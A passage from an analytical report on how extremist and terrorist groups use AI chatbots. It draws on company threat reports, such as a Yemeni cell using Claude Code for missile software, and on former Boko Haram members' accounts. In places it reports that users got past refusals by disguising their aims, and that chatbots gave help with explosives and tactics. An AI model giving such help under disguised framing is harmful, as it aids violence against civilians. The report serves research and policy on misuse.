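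Nimmo and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the people they investigated "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive abilities. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin reached a similar conclusion about terrorists. But OpenAI's conclusion adds little independent support for theirs, because it is based on investigations of spies, propagandists and scammers.

These overviews largely omit lone plotters because OpenAI handles violent users through a separate process, which it described eleven weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag worrying activity, trained staff read it in context, and the company bans users who break the rules. It investigates a small number of cases further. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others,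 even if the user has not named a target, method and time.

Companies usually tell only the user about a ban, even one for violence. OpenAI gave no figures for flagged conversations, bans or referrals to the police. The public learned of the ban on the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account only after the shooting.

### Anthropic's seven areas of harm

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and a much longer one on 10 September 2026. The latest, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). Terrorism is not a separate area. The report lists the actors as suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware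 vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel.

Anthropic linked one influence operation to the People's Mojahedin Organisation of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement that the United States listed as a terrorist organisation until 2012. The operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then pose as him in live political conversations with his contacts. They also collected material from more than 500 channels to build profiles of people inside Iran, sorted by city, age, job, political views and arrest history.

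Minniti had claimed, on thin evidence, that ISKP used profiling and tailored messages. Anthropic reports that another movement has now done both with a mainstream model. The case is important for understanding the risk of recruitment by chatbot, although Anthropic could not confirm how much genuine engagement the operation's accounts attracted.

In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, then built a dark web service where anyone could look up people connected with a particular political movement. There was no violence, so this is not terrorism on the usual definitions, but a violent group would want a searchable list of political enemies.

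In another case, someone whose aims matched those of Chinese state security used Claude to track Uyghur fighters who had joined the new Syrian army, in units that Beijing designates as terrorist. The user also tried to recruit informants with access to those units.

### Missile software in northern Yemen

The case nearest to operational use by a terrorist organisation was in Yemen. It is one of six about conventional weapons. Three of the others were in China and two were in Russia. According to Anthropic, a cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles, including one with a hypersonic glider.

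The members used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. It helped them write and test the kind of software that steers a missile and keeps it stable. They ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the first one's work.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the members disguised what the software was for and got some of the help they wanted. They then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours they returned to Claude to work out what went wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

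Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the cell and shared information with governments and companies. In introducing the weapons cases, it says "disrupted" means that it banned every account it could link to an actor, "which shut down the whole operation". That is too strong for Yemen, because the members had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, and they still had their hardware and knowledge. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could see only a limited part of the weapons programme.

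Anthropic did not name the organisation. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a report for The New York Times, wrote that the context made clear it was the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls most of northern Yemen. Volz is very likely right. The Houthis have fired ballistic missiles at Israel, about 2,000 kilometres from their capital, and it is hard to see who else in the area could be developing such weapons. But this is still an inference from Anthropic's own account, since the company published its conclusions and not the conversations. Baptista and Vicens (2026), in *Factbox-How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations*, a summary for Reuters, described the cases "as alleged by Anthropic".

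Whether the case counts as terrorism depends on the definition. The United States lists the Houthis as a terrorist organisation, but they govern millions of people and run an army. Engineers who develop missiles for the group have more in common with staff at a state weapons laboratory than with a teenager planning a knife attack. ICCT's definition, which covers violence outside regular warfare, fits them badly.

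The case bears on the forecasts, however the cell is classified. In the cases disclosed so far, the most ambitious technical help went to an organised team that already had weapons hardware and the expertise to work on it, whereas Hall expected AI's help with attacks to matter most to people acting alone. A programming tool is most useful to someone who can test the code and recognise when it is wrong. AI probably saved the cell labour, so that it needed fewer programmers or got its software written sooner. How much sooner is unknown, and the failed test is a reason not to assume that the software was good.

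### The biological cases

Anthropic's five biological cases, which attracted more alarm, concern working scientists. In the first, a safety filter blocked help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful. The application named civilian researchers, but the work would be done at a military research institute. In another, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can lead to vaccines but can also produce a more dangerous virus.

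Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries because identifying them could expose them to harm. Andrew Weber, a former American defence official who read the report before publication, went further than the evidence when he told Volz that it gave examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in the same article that the company did not know if the research was meant for weapons. The people involved were laboratory professionals, and Anthropic connects none of them to an extremist group.

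In the chikungunya case, the scientists' requests came through a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to American models. Anthropic closed the associated accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator returned within days.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google, Microsoft and Meta also publish threat research, much of it about state-backed hackers and influence networks. Companies rarely disclose what they do not look for in voluntary reports, but the Australian notice brought out some of this information. eSafety found that Google compared images uploaded to Gemini with a database of known child abuse images, but did not check them against known terrorist images. Google already checked for known terrorist images on YouTube and in shared Google Drive files, using fingerprints from the industry's common database. It also scanned users' text requests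 to Gemini for signs of child abuse, but not for terrorism.

Those answers cover the period to February 2024, and Google may have changed its practice since. For that period, though, Google's silence has little value as evidence, because the company could not have counted terrorists' requests to Gemini if it was not scanning for them.

The regulator learned much less about the others. It asked Meta only a few questions about its chatbot, Meta AI, which had not yet launched in Australia. X Corp challenged the notice before a tribunal, and by March 2025 eSafety had received no answers about Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic did not receive this notice.

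### 11.4 million banned accounts

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It bans accounts for breaking its usage policy, which forbids developing weapons, but also for breaking its consumer or commercial terms or for using Claude from a country where it offers no service. Its transparency page does not break down the total by reason, so it does not show how many accounts were banned for seeking help with weapons.

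The published total doesn't show how many of the banned accounts belonged to violent extremists. There would be 114 over the six months if one account in 100,000 did, and 11,400 if one in 1,000 did.

The number of accounts is also a poor measure of how many people are involved. One man in Bangladesh ran one of the influence operations in the September report, rotating through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Former Boko Haram members say their group moved between accounts too. Some bans were also mistakes. Users lodged 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed its decision in 42,000 of them, about one in ten. The number of wrong bans could be higher, because many people who lose an account probably open another instead of appealing.

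On the same page, by contrast, Anthropic says it sent 15,079 child abuse reports in those six months to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. Of these, 12,614 were for matches with known images, 2,018 were for new material that a classifier had caught, and 193 were for grooming, trafficking or similar dangers.

eSafety found the same contrast at Google. US law requires companies to report the child abuse images they find, which gives them a reason to count. These images are also easier to classify than terrorist use. A known abuse image is illegal whoever uploads it, while a question about the Islamic State's finances might come from a student, a journalist or a supporter. If two companies did publish counts of terrorist users, they might also define terrorism differently.

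The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires Anthropic to publish a separate report on content moderation for certain features of Claude's website. The most recent report listed in July 2026 covers a period that ended in December 2025, so it cannot explain the 11.4 million.

### What a company's silence is worth

Police and court cases show that AI misuse can occur without appearing in a company's disclosures. Livelsberger and the boy in Pirkkala both used ChatGPT to prepare attacks that they carried out in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's October 2025 summary of its reports did not list violence by individuals among the abuses.

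Anthropic investigates quite small influence operations, including one run by a single person in Kenya who generated political tweets in batches of 50, none of which got beyond a circle of fake accounts and local influencers. If an Islamic State media team had run a similar operation on Claude for months, Anthropic would probably have noticed and would have had good reason to publish the case. The absence of a published case is therefore fair evidence that no such team was operating on Claude at that scale. It is very weak evidence about whether a supporter has a chatbot translate an editorial once a week, because such a request looks like ordinary translation and is neither notable nor novel.

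The companies describe several limits on what they can know. Anthropic can see an influence operation while its makers plan it and write the material, but has to rely on outside research once they publish. Some of its users come through resellers or use access keys stolen from other customers, so their activity appears under someone else's name. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service that does not keep the content of requests.

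According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026), threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Each company then sees only part of the operation, and that part may look harmless. The companies have begun to share what they find with one another, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan account.

Companies choose some of the other limits on what they disclose. OpenAI restricts its reviewers' access to users' conversations to protect privacy. Anthropic withheld names when it could not tell whether scientists had done anything wrong. These decisions are defensible, and a company that published every suspicion about terrorism would eventually accuse someone innocent, such as a novelist. But privacy doesn't explain the missing totals, because a company can publish how many accounts it banned for supporting terrorism without identifying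 anyone, as Anthropic's child safety figures show.

In November 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorist organisations' use of generative AI every year. Its sponsor, August Pfluger, later asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to review the threat, writing that the nature and scope of the challenges "are not well understood", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026). A yearly assessment would need better data than AI companies now publish, starting with how many people they have banned for terrorism, how they define it, and how many cases they referred to the police.

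Activity on private computers would still be hidden, as a case in Mali shows. A consultant there used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. The system runs locally installed models on the service's own premises. Anthropic banned the consultant's account but acknowledged that this did not affect the system he had already delivered.

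## Boko Haram's use of chatbots, as told by former members, 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, a research group at Cambridge University, published "God has helped us, and so will AI", Antonia Juelich's study of how Boko Haram uses the leading chatbots. The title comes from a former commander. The former members Juelich interviewed described teams of specialists, visiting trainers and rules about who could ask questions. Former members can describe some of what AI companies cannot see or do not publish. Boko Haram is at the centre of a conflict that has killed about 43,000 people and displaced some 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

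### Who spoke, and when

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people in north-east Nigeria, according to a summary of her findings in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She interviewed each person about twice on average, so she could return to inconsistencies. The interviewees came from both factions, ISWAP and JAS. According to ADF Magazine, they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists whose last involvement was in 2024. One could speak about the use of AI in 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a report by the French news agency AFP.

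People who talk because they have come to trust a researcher are not a representative sample of Boko Haram, and commanders and technicians were more likely than ordinary fighters to have encountered AI. The interviewees' accounts can show that a practice existed, but not how many camps had adopted it.

Published reports give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* puts the latest in mid-2025, and Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. The Examiner's dates are right, since Juelich wrote in December that she conducted the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026.

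The earlier dates are probably when the events happened, not when the interviews took place. Discussing the study in *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Lawfare podcast (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich said that her interviews "cover" 2023, 2024 and the first part of 2025, which a journalist could easily mistake for the dates of the interviews. The difference affects how reliable the accounts are, because somebody who spoke in early 2026 about a training session in 2023 was recalling something more than two years old and had heard a great deal of news about AI since.

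### The trainers

A former commander told Juelich about a workshop where outsiders taught dozens of members, seated around a big screen, to use chatbots. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reports that the members called these men "the white guys". The laptops came with encryption software and VPNs, programs that hide where a user is connecting from. The commander said the workshop took place in 2023 or 2024 and was the first time he had seen OpenAI's logo.

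Other former ISWAP members described repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025. One brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory, according to HSToday. The trainers set up accounts, handed out laptops and gave help afterwards. According to ASIS International, Islamic State operatives also supplied paid subscriptions and taught both online and in person.

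JAS members said they had also been trained, but by different jihadist contacts. The two factions are enemies, so they would be unlikely to share teachers.

The evidence for who the trainers were comes from what the trainees understood at the time. Juelich links those who taught ISWAP to the Islamic State, which is plausible because ISWAP is one of its branches. The nickname does not identify them, since Nigerian fighters might have used it for Arabs as well as Europeans. Juelich also infers that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State branches, because the organisation has long spread technical skills such as weapons use, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics through its network. The inference is reasonable, but it is based on how the organisation usually works, not on testimony from members of those branches.

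If the dates are right, foreign operatives began teaching commanders to use chatbots within about a year of ChatGPT's release. Jihadist media had published very little advice on AI by then, so the movement seemed hesitant to researchers who read only that material. In the podcast by Byman and colleagues, Juelich said there was a big disconnect between what the groups present in public and what she found. An organisation has reasons to conceal its methods that a supporter with a Telegram channel doesn't have.

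### The AI units

Both factions set up special AI teams, which ASIS International says had between five and 20 people. According to HSToday, the members trained commanders, put questions to the chatbots and turned the answers into advice for the chain of command. They also managed accounts and subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State-linked contacts outside Nigeria.

A unit of five people with laptops is small enough that a faction could set one up without giving up much else, which makes the claim easier to believe. None of the published findings involves a model that either faction built or altered. The units worked on getting good answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, mostly by asking in English and Arabic.

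Only commanders of middle rank and above could use the tools. Ordinary fighters gave their questions to a commander or somebody in the unit, who passed back the answers. Juelich said in the podcast that the factions already restricted phones and the internet in similar ways, because they rely heavily on coercion and do not really trust their foot soldiers.

Juelich argues that this arrangement makes the skill more durable, since a faction that has people, devices and payments in place can lose one expert and carry on. The arrangement also means that much of what members know about AI is second-hand. One interviewee said that "they would ask the AI", and another, speaking of bombs, said that "they studied it". A fighter who received advice from above could not tell whether it came from a chatbot, a foreign trainer or the commander's own judgement. An order might also have carried more weight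 if the commander said the AI had recommended it. Some of Juelich's interviewees were senior enough to have used the tools themselves, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### What they asked for

The former members described using AI before, during and after attacks. The clearest example concerns captured equipment. Boko Haram takes much of its weaponry from soldiers and military bases, and when fighters seized something unfamiliar, they used to wait for a reply from operatives elsewhere or a visit from a trainer. Juelich said in the podcast that they now bring it back to camp, where commanders use a chatbot to find out what it is and how to maintain it. This saves time and doesn't require the chatbot to know anything secret.

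The commanders also asked about explosives, and some former members said the answers had made the group's bombs more powerful. They asked how to respond to the army's new measures, hide their activities and solve everyday supply problems. Some said they had used AI to improve armed drones. Accounts of AI use during attacks are harder to assess. Somebody with permission to use a chatbot would have needed a working connection during the fighting, so such use was probably rarer than use for planning beforehand or reviewing failures afterwards.

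The chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons and attacks, but former members said that trained users could often get an answer anyway.

The chatbots also invented facts, as they do for other users, and one interviewee remarked that "sometimes we still have to supplement with our brain". Juelich heard of people who died while experimenting with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions, but she could not tell whether the instructions were wrong or had been carried out badly. Wells had argued in 2024 that a plotter who trusted an invented fact could ruin his own plan, and these deaths may be an example. Other members thought chatbots reduced the risk. "Trial and error can kill you," one former fighter told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner. "AI gives you accuracy."

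Juelich said the factions knew that the chatbots could do more than they were getting out of them and saw their lack of technical expertise as the main limitation.

Some interviewees were open to weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. Juelich's own account, quoted by The Decoder, is more cautious than Chow's. She writes that, according to some, the group "had previously considered" such weapons, whereas Chow refers to terrorists' enthusiasm for using AI to develop them. Neither faction has acquired a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and everything the former members described doing with AI was conventional.

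### Crossing the trench

According to The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, Boko Haram members on motorcycles attacked a military base in eastern Nigeria but were stopped by a defensive trench, and they asked AI for help before trying again. A former ISWAP member told Juelich that "the next time we attacked, we could jump".

The fighters took the idea from a film in which motorcycles jump over bridges, and they did much of the work themselves. They told the chatbot which motorcycles they had and how far they needed to jump, and it gave them steps to follow. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots to Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* reports that the group's own mechanics altered the motorcycles and that the fighters practised before operations. Motorcyclists have been jumping over obstacles for a century, and a patient mechanic could have worked out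 much the same thing without a chatbot.

According to The Decoder, eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. If those were all the riders, more than two thirds of them died. That is a surprisingly high death rate for falls into a trench, even far from a hospital, and the figure may have grown as the story was retold or may cover many weeks. If it is accurate, the commander was willing to let fighters die until something worked, and AI was supposed to replace that kind of trial and error.

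The chatbot may still have convinced the men that their motorcycles could make the jump, or saved them some failed attempts. Without it they might have dropped the idea. The former member's account ends at the jump, so it is unclear whether the second assault succeeded, or whether it would have failed with the riders on foot. Someone could check part of the story by matching it to a particular attack, since the Nigerian army and local journalists record assaults on bases, and soldiers would remember motorcycles coming over the trench.

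### Twenty fighters instead of two hundred

A former fighter told Juelich that the group once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60. He said AI helped them learn that sending only 20 sometimes makes sense. Others also described better-coordinated attacks by smaller units.

Losing 60 men out of 200 is a strong reason to send fewer. At the same rate, a force of 20 would lose six, so deaths would fall even if the attacks were no more effective. Small raiding parties are also among the oldest ideas in guerrilla warfare, and the factions could have learned of them from people. Foreign jihadists were visiting the camps, and Juelich herself notes that armed groups have long passed on battlefield tactics through such contacts. A commander could have heard the same advice from a trainer, a veteran and a chatbot in the same month, and remembered the chatbot because it was the most novel source.

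The story is believable as an account of how a chatbot was used in a discussion. After a damaging failure, somebody typed in what had happened and asked what to do differently, and the answer matched what experienced fighters would have advised. This could matter in an organisation where subordinates are afraid to tell a commander that his plan was foolish, because a chatbot can't be punished for its advice. The evidence does not show that, without the chatbot, the group would have kept sending 200.

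The claim about explosives is the most serious. It is also the hardest to test, because the members could see that a blast was bigger but could not tell why. The factions were receiving visits from operatives of an organisation with long experience of making bombs. They were also experimenting, as the deaths in training show. The chatbots, the visitors or the experiments could have led to a better device.

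Juelich did not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, and she does not claim that it allowed any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a passage from her study about several small improvements that together "enabled complex operations", such as drone attacks on several sites at once, and the example includes intelligence about airport security. The passage is probably an illustration of how gains could combine rather than an account of a real operation, because none of the reported interviews describes one like it.

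### How far to trust the accounts

The study relies entirely on testimony. No chat log, seized laptop or account record from either faction has become public, so outsiders cannot check the testimony against dated messages as they can in the Windsor case.

The mention of Grok fits the claim that foreign contacts supplied paid subscriptions, since for most of 2024 only paying subscribers of X could use it. The mention of DeepSeek is harder to explain. Its chatbot existed from late 2023, but few people outside China had heard of it before January 2025, by which time most of the interviewees seem to have left the group. The person who could speak about 2025 may have named it, others may have heard about it from former comrades, or someone may have remembered the name from news coverage by the time Juelich asked.

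Former fighters have reasons to play down their own part, and saying "AI told us" shifts some of the responsibility for a bomb away from the speaker. But other details go against the speakers' interests. Admitting to helping improve explosives is risky for someone trying to return to civilian life, and a man who wanted to make his old unit sound formidable would be unlikely to mention that eighteen of its riders died practising a stunt. The complaints about wrong answers also sound like they come from people who really used a chatbot in 2024.

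The best reason to believe the central claims is that former members of rival factions, with different contacts and no shared loyalty, all described outside trainers, special teams and restricted access. It would be difficult for them to invent such specific, bureaucratic details separately. Their accounts are not completely independent, though, because one researcher asked the questions and former members of the two factions may have talked after they left.

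Agreement among former members is much better evidence of what they saw than of what caused it. Thirty commanders in a room with a projector can all testify that the session took place, but they could also all be wrong that the chatbot made the difference to their next attack, especially if foreign experts had just told them how powerful it was. The existence of training and units is therefore well supported, for claims of this kind. The reported improvements in bombs and tactics are sincere impressions that nobody has tested.

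### What the companies answered

Juelich briefed Anthropic and Google before publication. Google spokesman Karl Ryan told The New York Times that the company's technical experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". In the quoted reply, he disputed how useful the answers were but did not dispute that Boko Haram used Gemini.

It is unclear which responses the experts reviewed. If they read what former members remembered, they were judging paraphrases at least a year old, and someone may remember a detailed answer only vaguely. If Google had found the conversations in its own records, it would have the best available evidence of what happened, and publishing even a summary of them would settle more than Google's judgement does.

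Other companies gave the Washington Examiner more general statements. OpenAI said that its policies prohibit terrorist activity, that its systems are designed to refuse requests related to building weapons, and that it can close accounts, block related ones and work with the police. Anthropic mentioned automated safeguards and threat intelligence teams, and said that no company could counter such threats alone. In the quoted statements, neither company said whether it had looked for Boko Haram's accounts or found any.

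The accounts would be difficult to find because the units were small, some of the account management took place outside Nigeria, and VPNs hid where users were. The accounts would have shown a few people asking a mix of questions about engines, tactics, radios and weapons. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report starts too late to cover the period the former members described.

Companies made two broader arguments. One was that some of the help was "dual use", meaning it also has legitimate uses. Jumping a motorcycle is a sport, and a farmer may ask how to repair an engine. Juelich accepts this for jumping trenches, but told AFP that explosives are different and that the safeguards should have worked there. She is right about the distinction, but some requests fall in between. A soldier, a museum curator or a novelist might also ask for help identifying a captured weapon or reviewing a failed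 attack, so it is not obvious whether a chatbot should refuse. These ordinary requests seem to have given Boko Haram its most believable benefits.

The other argument was that safeguards had improved since 2024. Juelich doesn't dispute that some have, and her study did not assess the latest ones. She argues that companies' safeguards differ, so a group refused by one can go to another. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," she told the Washington Examiner. Tests published since then partly support her. In 2026, for instance, GAO investigators got attack plans from four of the six products that the former members named. These tests don't show whether Boko Haram's units still get useful answers, and no published interview covers the period after mid-2025.

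### What other researchers made of it

Few experts have disputed that Boko Haram used chatbots. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. He calls AI a "force multiplier" that improves what groups can already do without creating a new form of terrorism, according to Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026). He also thinks AI lets groups test and refine tactics without the risk of carrying them out. That may be true of planning on paper, but the deaths of the eighteen riders don't fit the claim well.

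Rebecca Hersman, an American national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that her own research had found the same emphasis on what she calls "operational assistance", such as help with surveillance and choosing targets. She said that interviews are not perfect alone but could become very valuable when combined with other information. She wants the US government to create a centre where officials with security clearance and company representatives could compare what they know. Such a centre could check Juelich's accounts against intelligence reports and the companies' records, which outsiders cannot do.

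Byman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University who hosted the podcast, called the study groundbreaking. He also co-wrote the CSIS paper on AI and terrorism that came out on the same day, which is much more cautious about AI's effects. The two positions are compatible, since an organisation can use a tool thoroughly even if it improves results only a little. The study also doesn't refute the sceptical case in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, because it adds a good deal of evidence about how the group used chatbots and less about whether they improved its results.

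The former members described commanders asking a chatbot questions and deciding whether to use the answers. Small Wars Journal went further than Juelich did, concluding from this study and others that AI was "automating" planning and decision-making in terrorist groups.

In September, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, used the study to argue in Breaking Defense that AI companies worry too much about weapons of mass destruction (*Overlooking the obvious*, 2026). Guns and explosives already kill thousands of people a year, and Brobst attributes many failed attacks to technical incompetence and poor logistics, which AI might remedy. He imagines al-Qaeda-linked fighters in Africa capturing a Russian machine gun that none of them can operate and using AI to translate the manual. Brobst's scenario is less speculative than he presents it, because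 Juelich's interviewees described much the same thing.

Brobst's historical comparison is weaker. He argues that the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 was far deadlier than the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 because the Oklahoma bombers had better information. But by his own account they learned from military training, manuals and a novel, so the necessary knowledge was already available to people with the time and materials to use it. He recommends that companies treat conventional weapons about as seriously as chemical and biological ones, and in particular tighten safeguards on translating technical manuals. That would affect one of the most plausible uses the former members described, but it would also somewhat hinder the many people who translate manuals for ordinary reasons.

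### Is Boko Haram unusual?

Klein sees no reason to think other groups would use AI differently. But Tricia Bacon of American University, who had recently returned from Mogadishu, said on the podcast by Byman and colleagues that al-Shabaab's use of AI seemed somewhat behind what Juelich had found in Nigeria. The pace of American air strikes has led the group to watch its members' phone and internet use closely, and it is already trying to spread drone skills that some of its members learned from the Houthis. Bacon thinks any organisation would struggle to absorb two new technologies at once.

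The Somali government is using AI against al-Shabaab. Its cameras across Mogadishu track vehicles, and Bacon says they have greatly reduced the group's ability to use car bombs there. The government is also about to deploy a system that monitors Somali-language social media. Bacon worries that it will also use these tools against political opponents.

Bacon said she does not know everything al-Shabaab is doing and would not bet on it staying behind. Before Juelich's interviews, an outsider might have been just as unsure about Boko Haram, because almost nothing the former members described had left a trace online. Initial research suggests that chatbots refuse fewer requests in Somali than in English, so a Somali-speaking group that took up AI might face weaker safeguards than the Nigerians did.

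## How the forecasts compare with the record

By December 2026, none of the eight predictions that experts made between 2020 and 2025 had fully come true. Two had partly come true. Four are marked "not seen" because there was no sign of them, but they may still come true, since most forecasters set no deadline. The other two are marked "cannot be told" because they may already have come true without leaving traces that researchers could find.

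| Prediction | Best evidence | Kind of evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A flood of propaganda | Fast-spreading AI videos on some platforms, but a small share of all images where anyone has counted | Documented | Partly |
| 2. Persuasive deepfakes | Cloned Hitler speeches with more than 50 million views, openly artificial | Documented | Not seen |
| 3. Recruitment by chatbot | Lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge; Chail's messages, which came after his plan | Claimed; documented | Cannot be told |
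| 4. Groups building their own models | Hitler characters, probably on existing models; an announced Nazi model | Documented; claimed | Not seen |
| 5. Help with attack planning and conventional weapons | At least eleven plots in Europe and North America; former Boko Haram members' accounts | Use documented, uplift claimed | Partly |
| 6. Help with chemical or biological weapons | Some former Boko Haram members' openness to such weapons; tests of chatbots | Claimed; possible | Not seen |
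| 7. Cyberattacks | AI-assisted break-ins by spies, criminals and an activist, none of them terrorists | Claimed by a company | Not seen |
| 8. Fundraising | AI images on an account collecting money for people in Syrian camps | Documented, but no sums known | Cannot be told |

### Propaganda, recruitment and weapons

The German study of right-wing networks found that AI had made fewer than 5 percent of images, too few to be the flood in the first prediction. Even if none of those images replaced one that somebody would have made by hand, AI added only about five to every 95. But the study did not measure machine-translated text, which is hard to recognise, or the slop jihad videos on TikTok.

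The prediction about deepfakes was that a significant audience would believe fabricated recordings of real people, or act on them. No published case shows this. In a brief for CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue that terrorists do not need people to believe a fake, because confusion or outrage may be enough. They may be right about the harm, but by that looser test almost any widely shared fake would confirm the prediction.

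On recruitment, *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot*, an HSToday article, concludes that Tumbler Ridge would be the strongest evidence of a chatbot acting as a relationship and not just a tool, if the lawsuits' allegations hold up. But if a chatbot talked someone into joining a movement and that person never came to the attention of the police, the case would not appear in any data set.

Whether extremists have built their own models depends partly on the definition. If writing a character for someone else's model counts, the far right had done it by early 2024, but the forecasters had something more ambitious in mind. Byman and Subrahmanian expect terrorists to rely "overwhelmingly" on commercial and open-source products, and the record so far shows them doing so.

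The fifth prediction has the most evidence behind it. Extremists' use of generative AI is well documented, but the prediction was that it would make attackers more capable. The best evidence for that is testimony from Nigeria, such as accounts of commanders who used a chatbot to identify captured weapons instead of waiting for an expert. The attack in New Delhi is now a slightly stronger case than it first appeared. According to Byman and Subrahmanian, a charge sheet that India's National Investigation Agency filed in May 2026 reportedly alleges that the main accused learned how to make a bomb from YouTube and ChatGPT. If he also learned from YouTube, he may not have needed the chatbot.

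No extremist is publicly known to have come materially closer to a chemical or biological weapon through AI. HSToday reports that Boko Haram's use of AI remains conventional, and the biological cases that Anthropic disclosed involved working scientists. Byman and Subrahmanian note that even the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had many scientists and engineers, achieved only limited weaponisation. They worry more about cults and nihilistic individuals than about groups such as the Islamic State, whose leaders would not want to kill large numbers of their own supporters.

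AI models are changing faster than the record of how extremist and terrorist groups use them. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it can't give the same assurance about today's models. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* assumes that no major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack has happened yet and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first may occur.

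### Cyberattacks

In 2009 Barack Obama warned that terrorists might attack with "a few key strokes on the computer". Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin looked back at such warnings in May 2026 and found that nobody had yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack, with or without AI, to a terrorist organisation.

A lack of skilled hackers is a weaker explanation than it used to be. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In one of its cases, a spying operation consistent with Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI agents to rewrite its malware whenever security products detected it. In another, criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters collective stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and posted it online to force a ransom payment. The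 French-speaking activist who broke into 14 organisations appears to have worked alone.

Anthropic chooses its most notable cases to report, so they are weak evidence of how common such attacks are. Glazzard and colleagues cite 2026 research that found AI had not yet significantly disrupted the business of cybercrime. Still, if one activist could manage 14 break-ins, a violent group could probably find someone to do the same. The better explanation for the absence of terrorist cases is Wells's from 2024, that a hack makes a poor spectacle.

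In *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (2026), Yuri Neves argues that cybercriminals currently drive the most sophisticated AI-enabled harms and that the boundary between them and extremists is eroding. But his examples of how extremists use AI are translation, propaganda, attack planning and misinformation, and do not include hacking.

The "not seen" verdict is fairly firm for destructive attacks, because victims notice them and a terrorist group would have strong reason to claim responsibility. Quiet theft of data or money would be much easier to miss.

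### Fundraising

The main study of AI and terrorist fundraising is *Terrorist Financing in the Age of Large Language Models*, a briefing published in February 2026 by the British think tank RUSI. It is by Jason Blazakis, a professor at the Middlebury Institute, where McGuffie and Newhouse had tested GPT-3. He reviewed academic work, policy papers and news reports between November 2025 and January 2026. The briefing separates direct misuse, such as writing appeals for donations, from indirect misuse, such as fraud, theft or hiding the proceeds.

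He writes that confirmed public examples of direct misuse "remain limited", and he describes none in which a terrorist group raised money with AI. The documented cases he cites come from states. North Korean hackers used AI-written text in targeted phishing, and Iranian operators used ChatGPT to help deceive people. His closest jihadist example is the synthetic newsreaders. They show that supporters can make professional-looking material, which might one day help with fundraising appeals, but he says they are not proof of widespread AI-enabled financing.

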